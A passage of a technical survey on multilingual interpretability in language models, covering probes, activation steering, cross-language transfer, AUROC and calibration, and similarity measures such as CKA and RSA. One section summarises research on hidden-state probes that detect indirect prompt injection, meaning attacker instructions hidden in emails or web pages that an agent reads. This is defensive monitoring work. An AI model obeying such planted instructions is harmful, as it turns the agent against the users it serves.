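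The language of a sentence is usually obvious from its text. In *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained probes to identify it in six models, using English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. Average accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 points between layer 0, where the model has only looked up each token's starting vector, and layer 1. In five of the six models, the average accuracy of linear probes was within half a point of that of MLPs, so the boundaries between languages are mostly flat.

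An earlier version of the study, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), gives results by language. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from exactly 20% at layer 0, which is chance for five languages, to at least 99.5% in every language after the first layer. This jump may only show that information from earlier words has reached the final token, rather than that the first layer works out the language. The probes used the final token's hidden state, which at layer 0 depends only on that token. The token may be a punctuation mark or something else that reveals little about the language. The first layer is the earliest point at which its hidden state can receive information from the words before it.

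In gpt-oss-20b, the linear probe's accuracy on Chinese averaged 71.6% across layers, while the MLP's averaged 80.1%. These scores are oddly low, because a single Chinese character is enough to distinguish Chinese from the other four languages, and a text-only classifier should score close to 100%. The model therefore received enough information to identify Chinese, and the problem is in reading that information from the final token.

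The directions that carry this information can also change from layer to layer. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), probes trained on ten languages reached at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model when given the full hidden state. The paper then separated the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the hidden states from the rest. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models and most of the BLOOM models, probes restricted to the main directions fell to about chance, while probes restricted to the remaining directions reached 99% or more. A researcher who kept only the main directions, a common way to simplify data, would wrongly conclude that the middle layers had discarded the language.

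### Whether the model uses a decodable direction

A probe can find information that has no effect on a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) changed hidden states in two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, as they generated text, to test whether information about language identity affects their output. The tests paired English with Chinese and with Spanish, but did not include Arabic.

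For each layer, Srivastav took hidden states from 20,000 pairs of translated United Nations sentences. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and selected the component that best separated the two languages. He then steered the model by moving its hidden states along that direction d:

h′ = h + α Δ d

Δ is the average distance between English and Chinese states along d, so α = 1 moves an English state by that distance.

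With English prompts, Qwen normally wrote no Chinese. Steering with α = 5 at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of its output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% when Srivastav moved the states the same distance in a random direction. Steering from Chinese to English also worked. This is strong evidence that the direction can control Qwen's output language. The evidence is somewhat weaker for Llama, where random changes in late layers also altered the language.

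However, the direction's effect on output varies across layers much more than probes' ability to read it. Steering Qwen from English to Chinese worked poorly in early layers and at layer 12, and best between layers 17 and 23. Srivastav removed the direction from Qwen's hidden states during Chinese prompts. Removing it in an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters at its normal 89%, while removing it in the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%, with the model mostly switching to English. After an earlier removal, later layers could presumably recover the language from other directions or from other tokens in the prompt. Changing a single direction can therefore be enough to change the output language, even if the model also stores the language elsewhere.

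Srivastav's direction did not come from a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that Kim and Lee's probes found directions that the models use. Several of the best results also needed two or three times the normal difference between languages, which may push hidden states outside their usual range.

Srivastav also claims that steering preserves meaning, but his examples are mixed. Given a Chinese sentence about Bob Dylan's 2016 Nobel Prize, the unsteered model correctly confirmed in Chinese that Dylan had won it. When steered into English at layer 18, the model said he had never won it. In another example, steering turned Llama's Spanish refusal of a harmful request into an English refusal. Srivastav infers that safety training in English carries over to other languages, but one example is far too little evidence for that.

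### Why a probe may do worse in Arabic or Chinese

If a probe scores lower in Arabic than in English, and the text-only baselines don't account for the gap, several possible causes remain.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is at another position or layer | Train probes at every layer and at several positions | The gap shrinks when each language uses its own best layer and position |
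| The information is coded non-linearly | Train an MLP as well, with the same control task | The MLP closes the gap and remains selective |
| The Arabic labels are noisier | Have Arabic speakers correct the labels | Accuracy rises with the corrected labels |
| The Arabic examples are fewer or less varied | Match the examples for number, topic and word frequency, and vary the size of the training set | The gap shrinks on matched examples, or Arabic accuracy is still rising with more data |
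| The information is absent | Test whether the model behaves as if it had the information | The gap survives the other checks and the model also fails the task in Arabic |

The best layer often differs between languages. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers in English and Hindi. At the last token of the answer, the best layers were 19 for English and 15 for Hindi in Llama 3.1, 15 and 19 in Mistral, and 27 and 16 in Qwen2.5. Comparing the two languages only at layer 27 in Qwen2.5 would have put Hindi at a disadvantage. Within Arabic, Sallouh and colleagues identified dialects less accurately from the middle layers than from early or late ones.

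Non-linear coding is probably a less common cause. In the English and Hindi study, MLPs rarely did much better than linear probes and sometimes did much worse, most likely because they overfitted small sets of examples. The Chinese result for gpt-oss-20b is an exception. An MLP's higher score should count only if the MLP is still selective, because Hewitt and Liang's MLP easily memorised random labels.

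Noisy test labels limit the score a probe can reach. If translation errors give 10% of the Arabic test statements the wrong label, a probe that is always right will score only 90%. Correcting the test labels removes that limit, and correcting the training labels as well shows whether the errors also made the probe worse.

More training data can raise a probe's accuracy by several points. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. The variety of the examples also matters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which tested probes for words and their inflections in several languages, found that most errors came from rare words and rare grammatical categories. An Arabic training set may contain fewer examples of each written form than an English set of the same size, so using the same number of sentences doesn't guarantee that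 both probes are trained equally well.

Absence is the hardest of these explanations to establish, because an untried probe might still find the information. If the model does the task correctly in Arabic without relying on a shortcut, the information must be somewhere in its computation. Absence becomes the most plausible explanation when the model fails the task and every reasonable probe fails too.

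### Equal scores and different directions

Suppose the English and Arabic probes pass all these checks and both score 95%, with equal selectivity and equal advantages over the text-only baseline. This establishes level (b) but not level (d), because each language has its own w and the two could point in different directions.

Li and colleagues compared the probes' weights directly by measuring the cosine between them, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For hotel reviews in Qwen-1.8B, the German and French probes had cosines above 0.6 with the English one in most layers. They also report strong similarity among the languages with a lot of text, including Chinese. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions would have cosines very close to 0, so these languages' probes were clearly related.

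Low cosines are less informative. The cosines for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya were typically below 0.3, but a probe that barely beats chance has mostly random weights, so its cosine with any other probe will be low. Even two good English probes trained on different sentences can have different weights if several directions carry the same information. The cosine between two such probes would show how much similarity to expect within one language.

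A more direct test is to try each probe on the other language. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes on Qwen3-8B did equally well in English and Chinese when trained and tested in the same language, but somewhat worse when tested in the other one. The cross-language test revealed a difference that equal performance within each language had not ruled out.

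## Probes trained in one language and tested in another

A researcher can test whether two languages use the same directions (level (d)) by training a probe on English hidden states and applying it to Arabic ones without retraining. If the probe transfers well, a direction that separates true from false statements in English also separates them in Arabic. Poor transfer is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes, some of which are compatible with a shared direction.

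### The transfer matrix

Researchers usually present the results as a transfer matrix, with a row for each training language and a column for each test language. These accuracies are invented:

| | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese | Tested on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Trained on Chinese | 89% | 92% | 75% |
| Trained on Arabic | 86% | 82% | 80% |

The diagonal contains the native probes, which are trained and tested in the same language. Transfer is compared fairly within a column, where every probe is tested on the same items. The English probe scores 78% in Arabic, 2 points below the native Arabic probe, and 88% in Chinese, 4 points below the native Chinese probe. Comparing scores along the English row makes transfer to Arabic look much worse than transfer to Chinese, with drops of 17 and 7 points from the English score, but the property may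 be harder for any probe to decode in Arabic.

For a fair comparison, the native probe also needs as many training examples as the English probe. With fewer, it would do worse and make transfer look better. If the items are translations, all versions of a statement should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the English probe could learn that "Lyon is in France" is true and then be tested on the Arabic version.

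### An offset between languages

A probe can fail in Arabic even when its direction is exactly right. Suppose an English probe calls a statement true if its score, w · h + b, is above 0. True English statements score near +1 and false ones near −1. Suppose also that each Arabic hidden state equals the English one plus a constant vector c. Then:

Arabic score = w · (h + c) + b = English score + w · c

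If w · c is 1.5, true Arabic statements score near +2.5 and false ones near +0.5. The probe classifies all of them as true, so if half of them are actually true, its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

Yet every true Arabic statement still scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. It uses no threshold, so adding 1.5 to every score doesn't change it.

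A third measure is accuracy after removing each language's average hidden state. The average Arabic score here is 1.5, so the correction moves the Arabic scores back to +1 and −1 and accuracy rises to 100%. The three measures together distinguish several cases:

| Arabic scores | Accuracy with the English threshold | AUROC | Accuracy with averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True +1, false −1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
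| True +2.5, false +0.5 | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Unrelated to truth | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| True −1, false +1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The first measure shows how well an unmodified English-trained monitor works on Arabic text. AUROC is more informative about whether the languages share a direction. The third measure shows whether a sample of unlabelled Arabic text is enough to correct the threshold.

Subtracting each language's average score works reliably only if the languages have similar proportions of true statements. If only 10% of the Arabic statements were true, the average Arabic score would be 0.7, and false statements would score −0.2 after the correction. Slight variation would then push many of them over the threshold.

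### Hallucinations in English and Arabic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether internal signs of hallucination, in which a model presents a false answer as fact, carry over between English and Arabic. Six models answered questions in both languages from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o translated the questions, and the researchers corrected the translations by hand, keeping 772 of the 817 questions. GPT-4o also labelled each answer as hallucinated or not, and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 180.

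The researchers then trained a small neural network, the detector, to predict the labels from measurements of the model's internals. The table gives its AUROC. ALLaM and SILMA are Arabic-focused models, and the other four are multilingual.

| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
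| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Transfer was almost complete in Phi-4-mini and failed in SILMA. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models transfer better because they train on more balanced data. Aya only partly fits this explanation, because its English-trained detector worked well in Arabic but its Arabic-trained detector lost 0.26 in English. Small differences in the table mean little, because each test set had only about 190 questions.

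A single measure of a detector's performance can be misleading. For ALLaM, a hallucination detector trained in English ranked Arabic answers no better than chance, but its F1 score was 81%. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Most of the answers were hallucinations, so a detector can get a high F1 by flagging nearly every answer.

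SILMA's result is stranger because one AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the ranking was partly reversed. A detector trained only on hidden-state measurements scored 0.68 when trained and tested in English and 0.76 when trained and tested in Arabic, but 0.32 when trained on English and tested on Arabic. The patterns that indicated a hallucination in English tended to indicate a correct answer in Arabic. A detector that used only attention and token probabilities transferred well from English to Arabic, scoring 0.75. The information was therefore available in both languages, and part of it transferred, but the full detector still failed.

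Even the successful transfers are not direct evidence for level (d), because the detector uses summary measures rather than the hidden states themselves. These measures include how similar a hidden state is to the one two layers later, how attention changes between layers, and how confident the model is in each token. If the numbers in every Arabic hidden state were reordered in the same way, the cosine similarity between layers would not change. A detector based on such measures can therefore transfer between languages even if the model uses different directions for them.

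The comparison with native detectors isn't perfectly fair either, because the researchers scaled the measurements differently for the native tests, which could explain some of the gap. For transfer between languages, they rescaled every measurement separately in English and Arabic so that it had the same distribution in both. This removes offsets between the languages, as subtracting the averages does, so the results don't show how an English detector would perform on Arabic with its original English scaling.

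### A change of language or a change of questions

Alansari and colleagues also trained and tested detectors on HalluScore, a set of 827 questions written independently in Arabic that covers topics including Arabic culture and religion. They report that detectors generally transfer better between the two Arabic datasets than between languages. If changing the language disrupts the signal more than changing the subject does, that is evidence that part of the signal is language-specific.

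The average results over the six models give some support for this. On the Arabic TruthfulQA questions, native detectors average 0.75, detectors trained on HalluScore 0.68 and detectors trained on English 0.63. But the HalluScore detectors beat the English ones only because of SILMA. Without that model, both kinds of detector average 0.66.

On the HalluScore questions, detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA average 0.70 and those trained on English TruthfulQA average 0.65. The Arabic-trained detectors score higher for five of the six models. This is a better test of the effect of language because the two training sets contain the same questions. But some models gave very few correct answers to HalluScore. Phi-4-mini's F1 scores imply that it avoided hallucination on only nine of the 206 test questions, which is too few to measure a ranking accurately.

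The English-trained detectors did better than chance on HalluScore in every model, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.76. Since HalluScore is not a translation of TruthfulQA, these results suggest that matched questions don't account for all of the transfer.

### Whether an answer is correct

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested for shared directions more directly in *Shared Doubt*. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct, using a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the answer. The study covered English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. It did not cover Arabic or Chinese, but including Russian and Japanese does test whether the probes transfer across scripts.

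These are the AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions that people translated from English:

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| French | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Polish | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The English probe transferred imperfectly to Japanese. It scored the same in Japanese as in English, but the native Japanese probe scored higher, at 0.87. This gap was as large as the one in Russian. On a second set of questions, adapted from Global-MMLU, the English probe scored at most 0.03 below the native probe in any language.

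The training language also affected the scores, but not consistently. Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probes for their main results on French. On Japanese MKQA questions, the French probe for Qwen3 scored 0.64, compared with 0.78 for the English one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the French probe scored higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.64. Researchers who tested one model with one training language could therefore have concluded either that Japanese shares the direction well or that it hardly shares it at all.

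Something like the invented offset also appeared in these experiments. In Llama, the French probe ranked Spanish answers to MKQA almost as well as the native Spanish probe (0.77 against 0.81), but its probabilities were badly wrong. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probability a probe assigns and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.54, compared with 0.12 for the native probe. Llama answered only 24% of the Spanish questions correctly, so probabilities that were too low could produce an error of at most 0.24, and the French probe's must have been far too high.

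Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration generally transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. This pattern doesn't explain this case, since Llama's accuracy in French was 27%. A shift in the hidden states is a plausible alternative explanation.

The probes also may not have found anything specific to correctness. They were compared with sequence likelihood, the length-adjusted probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training. On Qwen3's answers to MKQA, sequence likelihood ranked answers better than the English-trained probe in all five other languages. On the Global-MMLU questions, the probe did better in four of the five. The shared direction may largely represent how certain the model is of its wording. That would still be shared information, but a weaker finding than a common representation of correctness.

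### Prompt injection in English and Chinese

The strongest transfer result for English and Chinese comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. The researchers trained linear probes to detect whether an AI agent's latest tool output contained an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. The probes read the hidden state just before the model began its reply.

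For the comparison between languages, the researchers built a Chinese replica of AgentDojo, a standard English test of attacks on agents, and kept its structure. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Trained on Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Trained on both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Probes trained in one language mostly worked in the other, but they made roughly two to two and a half times as many errors as probes trained in the test language. Given one Chinese case with an attack and one without, the English probe ranked the pair wrongly 6.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the Chinese probe. On English pairs, the Chinese probe was wrong 4.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the English probe. Transfer from Chinese to English was also more stable across layers than transfer from English to Chinese.

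None of the tasks, attacks or agent instructions in the test cases appeared in training, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a particular attack. But a Chinese replica with the same structure may keep tool names, email addresses or the way attacks are set off from the surrounding text, which the probe could use. Attacks written independently by Chinese speakers would be a harder test. A working monitor also needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in English would suit Chinese.

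### Shared surface cues

Any successful transfer could depend on a surface cue that both languages share, such as numerals, names in Latin script or statement length. If the false statements in an English dataset are longer than the true ones, a probe that detects only length will probably work on the statements' Arabic translations too.

*CrossHallu* may give detectors another cue, because it instructed GPT-4o to label replies such as "I don't know" as not hallucinated. These replies are short in any language, so a detector could beat chance in English and Arabic by recognising them, without detecting false answers.

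The usual text-only baseline does little to answer this objection. A classifier trained on English words will fail in Arabic because the two languages share almost no written words, so a probe can easily beat it. A better baseline uses only features that exist in both languages, such as the number of tokens, digits, Latin letters and punctuation marks. Researchers should train it in English and test it in Arabic, as they do with the probe. If the baseline scores 0.70 and the probe 0.72, the transfer is weak evidence of shared meaning.

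Researchers can also train probes on examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Li and Kim (2026) did this for English grammaticality in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, so a grammaticality probe might be detecting probability instead. Li and Kim therefore trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Across 25 models, this lowered average accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, so sentence probability explains little of the probes' success.

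They used a very simple probe, whose direction is the average hidden state of grammatical sentences minus that of ungrammatical ones. They also built a transfer matrix for 40 kinds of English test sentence, training on one kind and testing on another. Similar length and shared words improved accuracy somewhat, but transfer remained well above chance after they adjusted for both. As a check, they trained probes on the token just before a sentence became ungrammatical, where there was no signal beyond noise.

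In a separate test on 67 English datasets, probes succeeded on 13% in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and 94% in Qwen3-14B. Li and Kim also used Mandarin, Russian, French, German and Hebrew sentences, and report that the representation of grammaticality generalises across languages to some degree. Their control for sentence probability used English sentences, so it doesn't rule out cues that English and Mandarin share. Researchers could apply the same method across languages, for example by training probes on English data in which false statements are longer and testing them on Arabic data in which false statements are shorter.

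### When transfer fails

When a probe trained on English fails on Arabic, the failure is evidence about whether the two languages share a representation only if a probe trained on Arabic does better than chance at the same layer. Otherwise, there may be nothing at that layer for either probe to detect.

When a probe trained on English fails on Arabic, the cause may be an offset that shifts all the Arabic scores, which can lower accuracy at a fixed threshold but leaves AUROC unchanged. The best layer for the probe may also differ between the two languages, or the probe may have learned a cue that exists only in English. Several directions often carry the same information, and training on English alone does not favour one that also works in Arabic.

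A probe trained on two languages together can work in both even if they don't share a direction. In the prompt-injection study, a probe trained on English and Chinese did about as well as the probes trained on each language alone, so one direction was enough to classify both. But suppose true statements lie to the right of false ones in English and above them in Chinese. A probe that adds the two coordinates then works in both languages, although each language uses only one of them. A better test is to train on English and Chinese and test on Arabic, which wasn't in the training data.

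A researcher can also check whether the geometry is the same even though the directions differ. After subtracting each language's average, the researcher uses matched sentences to find the rotation that best maps Arabic hidden states onto English ones, then applies the English probe to the rotated states of new Arabic sentences. If the probe now works, the languages match at level (c), and the probe failed before because the two languages store the same information along different directions.

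## Measures of similarity between hidden states

Similarity measures need only matched sentences, while a probe needs labelled examples and tests one property at a time. A researcher runs English sentences and their Arabic translations through a model, reduces each sentence to one vector per layer (usually the average of its tokens' hidden states), and calculates how similar the two sets of vectors are. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hidden states because each ignores different properties of the vectors.

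### Cosine similarity and translation retrieval

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, and ignores their lengths. *LinguaMap* uses it to compare prompts in English and other languages layer by layer.

A high cosine between two hidden states doesn't by itself show that they represent similar meanings, because hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 0.995, although the difference between them is the same. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann found that random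 pairs of hidden states in Qwen3-8B had an average cosine of 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 between an English sentence and its Arabic translation would therefore be no evidence that the model represents their meanings similarly.

Translation retrieval tests whether a sentence's vector is closer to that of its translation than to those of other sentences. Von Rad and colleagues used this kind of test to compare tokenisers. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, took 10,000 English sentences and searched for the nearest vector to each, by cosine similarity, among 10,000 sentences in another language. The score is the share of searches that find the true translation, so chance is 0.01%. It doesn't measure how close the match is or how narrowly it beats the runner-up. It also depends on the alternatives, since "Lyon is in France" is easier to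 pick out among sentences about cooking than among sentences about French cities.

### RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, first measures the distances between sentence vectors within each language. A set of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs, so this gives one list of 4,950 distances for English and another for Arabic. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists. It is high if sentences that are close together in English are also close together in Arabic, even if the English and Arabic vectors lie in different parts of the space.

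Linear CKA is a closely related measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let each row of X be the vector for an English sentence and the same row of Y the vector for its Arabic translation, with each column's average subtracted. Then:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large if English and Arabic coordinates vary together across sentences, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA is also the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between every pair of sentences within each language.

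CKA is unaffected by rotation, reflection, overall scaling or a constant offset. Invariance to rotation makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. Del and Fishel argue that it makes much less sense when comparing two languages in one model. The same later layers process both languages and apply fixed weights to each neuron, so it matters whether the same neurons respond. Del and Fishel's alternative, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), correlates each neuron's values on English sentences with its values on the translations, then averages the absolute correlations.

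### The same geometry in different directions

Suppose a model's hidden states contain two numbers. In English, the first is positive for true statements and the second is positive for statements about Lyon. The Arabic states are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees:

| Statement | English state | Arabic state |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France (true) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Lyon is in Peru (false) | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
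| Cusco is in Peru (true) | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Cusco is in France (false) | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The columns already average zero. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 16 on its diagonal, and YᵀX has −4 and 16 off its diagonal. All the other entries are zero, so:

CKA = (4² + 16²) / (√(16² + 4²) × √(4² + 16²)) = 272 / 272 = 1

An English probe classifies a statement as true if the first number in its hidden state is positive. In Arabic, that number encodes the city, so the probe classifies both Cusco statements as true and both Lyon statements as false, and is correct for half of the four statements.

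| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| CKA | 1 |
| RSA | 1 |
| Cosine between each statement and its translation | 0 |
| Translation retrieval | 0 of 4 |
| ANC | 0 |
| English probe tested on Arabic | 50% |
| Arabic probe tested on Arabic | 100% |

The two languages have the same geometry up to a rotation (level c) but different directions (level d). If later layers read truth from the first number in both languages, the model will get half of these statements wrong in Arabic even though the CKA score is perfect.

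ANC can also mislead because it uses absolute correlations. If the Arabic states were the English ones with every sign reversed, ANC would be 1, but the English probe would be wrong every time.

### Offsets and dominating dimensions

A constant offset between languages usually lowers the cosine between translations and can make retrieval fail. It does not affect RSA based on distances. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that it does not affect CKA either, because centring removes it. Researchers can also remove the offset before measuring cosine or retrieval by subtracting each language's average hidden state.

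Dominating dimensions are a bigger problem for CKA, which gives far more weight to directions along which the states vary a lot. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of ten others. If English and Arabic match only along the first direction, CKA is 100² / (100² + 10) = 0.999. If they match only along the other ten, CKA is 10 / (100² + 10) = 0.001. But the first direction might represent something trivial, such as sentence length, while the other ten represent most of the meaning.

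Del and Fishel found a case in which CKA missed a real similarity. They trained a variant of XLM-R called Normformer on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. CKA between languages fell to about zero in the second half of the model, and a second training run gave the same result. Yet retrieval using those layers found more than half of the French translations. After training on the XNLI task in English alone, the model scored 79% in English and 72% in French. They suspect that CKA's weighting by variance or its denominator is responsible, but did not establish the cause.

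Holmström and colleagues' comparison suggests that this failure is not limited to one small model. They applied four measures to 21 models, using 1,012 sentences in ten languages, including English, Chinese and Arabic. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks in English and tested it in other languages. The transfer score below is each model's average accuracy in those languages. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) measures how often the five nearest neighbours of a token's hidden state include tokens from other languages, and how many languages those neighbours cover.

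| Model | CKA | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

CKA barely distinguishes OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English, from Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages and dialects. Across the 21 models, CKA had no clear relationship with transfer, while ILO had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, which held after controlling for model size and family. At the layer where another measure of sharing peaked, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and BLOOM-7.1B, so CKA at such a layer may describe little besides those two directions.

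ILO doesn't measure whether neighbouring tokens mean the same thing, so an Arabic full stop next to an English one counts as overlap. Because the scores pool ten languages, they also don't show how close Arabic is to English.

### Baselines for a similarity score

The most basic baseline for cosine similarity is the cosine between unrelated sentences. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) divides the average cosine between translations by the average cosine between different items within the other language. If translations average 0.995 and unrelated items average 0.99, the ratio is about 1.005, so translations are barely more similar than unrelated items despite their high cosine. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares translations with non-matching sentence pairs at every layer and finds the largest difference in the middle layers. This difference is better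 evidence of shared content in those layers than a high cosine alone.

CKA needs a baseline of shuffled pairings. The researcher keeps both sets of sentences, matches them at random and recalculates the score many times. One might expect about zero, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that raw CKA between unrelated data rises with the number of dimensions d and falls with the number of examples n. If the variance is spread evenly over the dimensions, the baseline is roughly:

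CKA for unrelated data ≈ d / (n + d)

With 2,048 dimensions and 1,012 sentences, the baseline is 0.67, but it falls to 0.01 if the variance is spread over only ten dimensions. OPT's hidden states vary along thousands of dimensions, so some of its 0.58 could be baseline. A corrected version, debiased CKA, has a baseline of zero, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026).

Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to set a threshold t that, for example, 95% of them fall below. They count any score under t as zero and rescale the rest:

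calibrated score = (score − t) / (1 − t)

If CKA is 0.70 and t is 0.62, the calibrated score is only 0.21. A study that reports the highest score among many layer pairs has to repeat that search in every shuffle, because the highest of many random scores is also high.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to earlier claims that image and language models become more alike as they grow. The trend largely disappeared when measured with CKA, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the calibration could have removed the CKA trend, because the threshold may follow whichever layer has the highest baseline. This objection largely doesn't apply to neighbour-based measures, because their baseline doesn't depend on the model's width.

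Shuffling rules out chance as the explanation for a high similarity score, but not similarity in form. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, show this in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They paired English sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Their score reflects how often sentences that are nearest neighbours in one set have counterparts that are close together in the other. It is 0 for random pairings and 1 for perfect agreement. The paired sentences scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the hidden states of the last six tokens, and above 0.4 when they averaged them.

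Translations often share grammatical structure as well as meaning, so a similarity score of 0.7 between English and Arabic could reflect shared grammar rather than shared meaning. A useful control would be to compare each sentence with one in the other language that has the same grammatical structure but a different meaning.

Paraphrases within one language show how much similarity to expect when only the wording changes. In DeepSeek-V3, English paraphrases had low similarity in early layers and high similarity in middle layers. Translations into six languages, including Chinese and Arabic, followed a similar pattern. Low similarity between English and Arabic in early layers may therefore not be due to the change of language, since rewording a sentence in English has much the same effect.

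*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet. For each pair of sentences, it divides the number of SAE features active in both by the number active in at least one. This share averaged 0.54 for Serbian paraphrases and 0.31 for random pairs. For the same sentence in the two alphabets, it averaged 0.58 across five models, with 0.50 in the smallest and 0.65 in the largest. On average, changing the script altered the active features no more than rewording did, which suggests that a difference in script alone need not make a model represent Arabic and English differently.

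Paraphrases are an imperfect ceiling, however. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that two paraphrases can carry different amounts of information, and argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to assign more similar probabilities to paraphrases than to translations.

### Cognitive reflection problems

Cognitive reflection problems invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *The Reasoning-Like Capabilities of Large Language Models across Different Languages* (Stolle, Yu and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 on such problems in four languages and repeated the work with Gemma and Llama models. Some problems were everyday scenarios, and others were equivalent mathematical questions.

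Language significantly affected performance on the scenario problems, which depend on fine points of meaning. But representational similarity analysis (RSA) showed that the same question produced similar internal activations across languages. Stolle and colleagues conclude that the model represents meaning in a language-independent space.

RSA can't fully support that conclusion, because it would give the same score if one language's activations were rotated or shifted relative to another's. The result therefore supports level (c) at most. Translated problems also contain the same numbers, which could make their activations similar. Stolle and colleagues did control for similar inputs and outputs when they compared the scenario and mathematical versions of a problem, and the similarity remained. But that control applies to the comparison between formats, and the comparison between languages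 needs one too. Their summary of the results gives no separate findings for Chinese or Arabic.

When the model wrote out its reasoning, its performance improved and its activations became more similar across languages. The written reasoning might have helped it represent the problem in a common form, or it might only have added more matching text.

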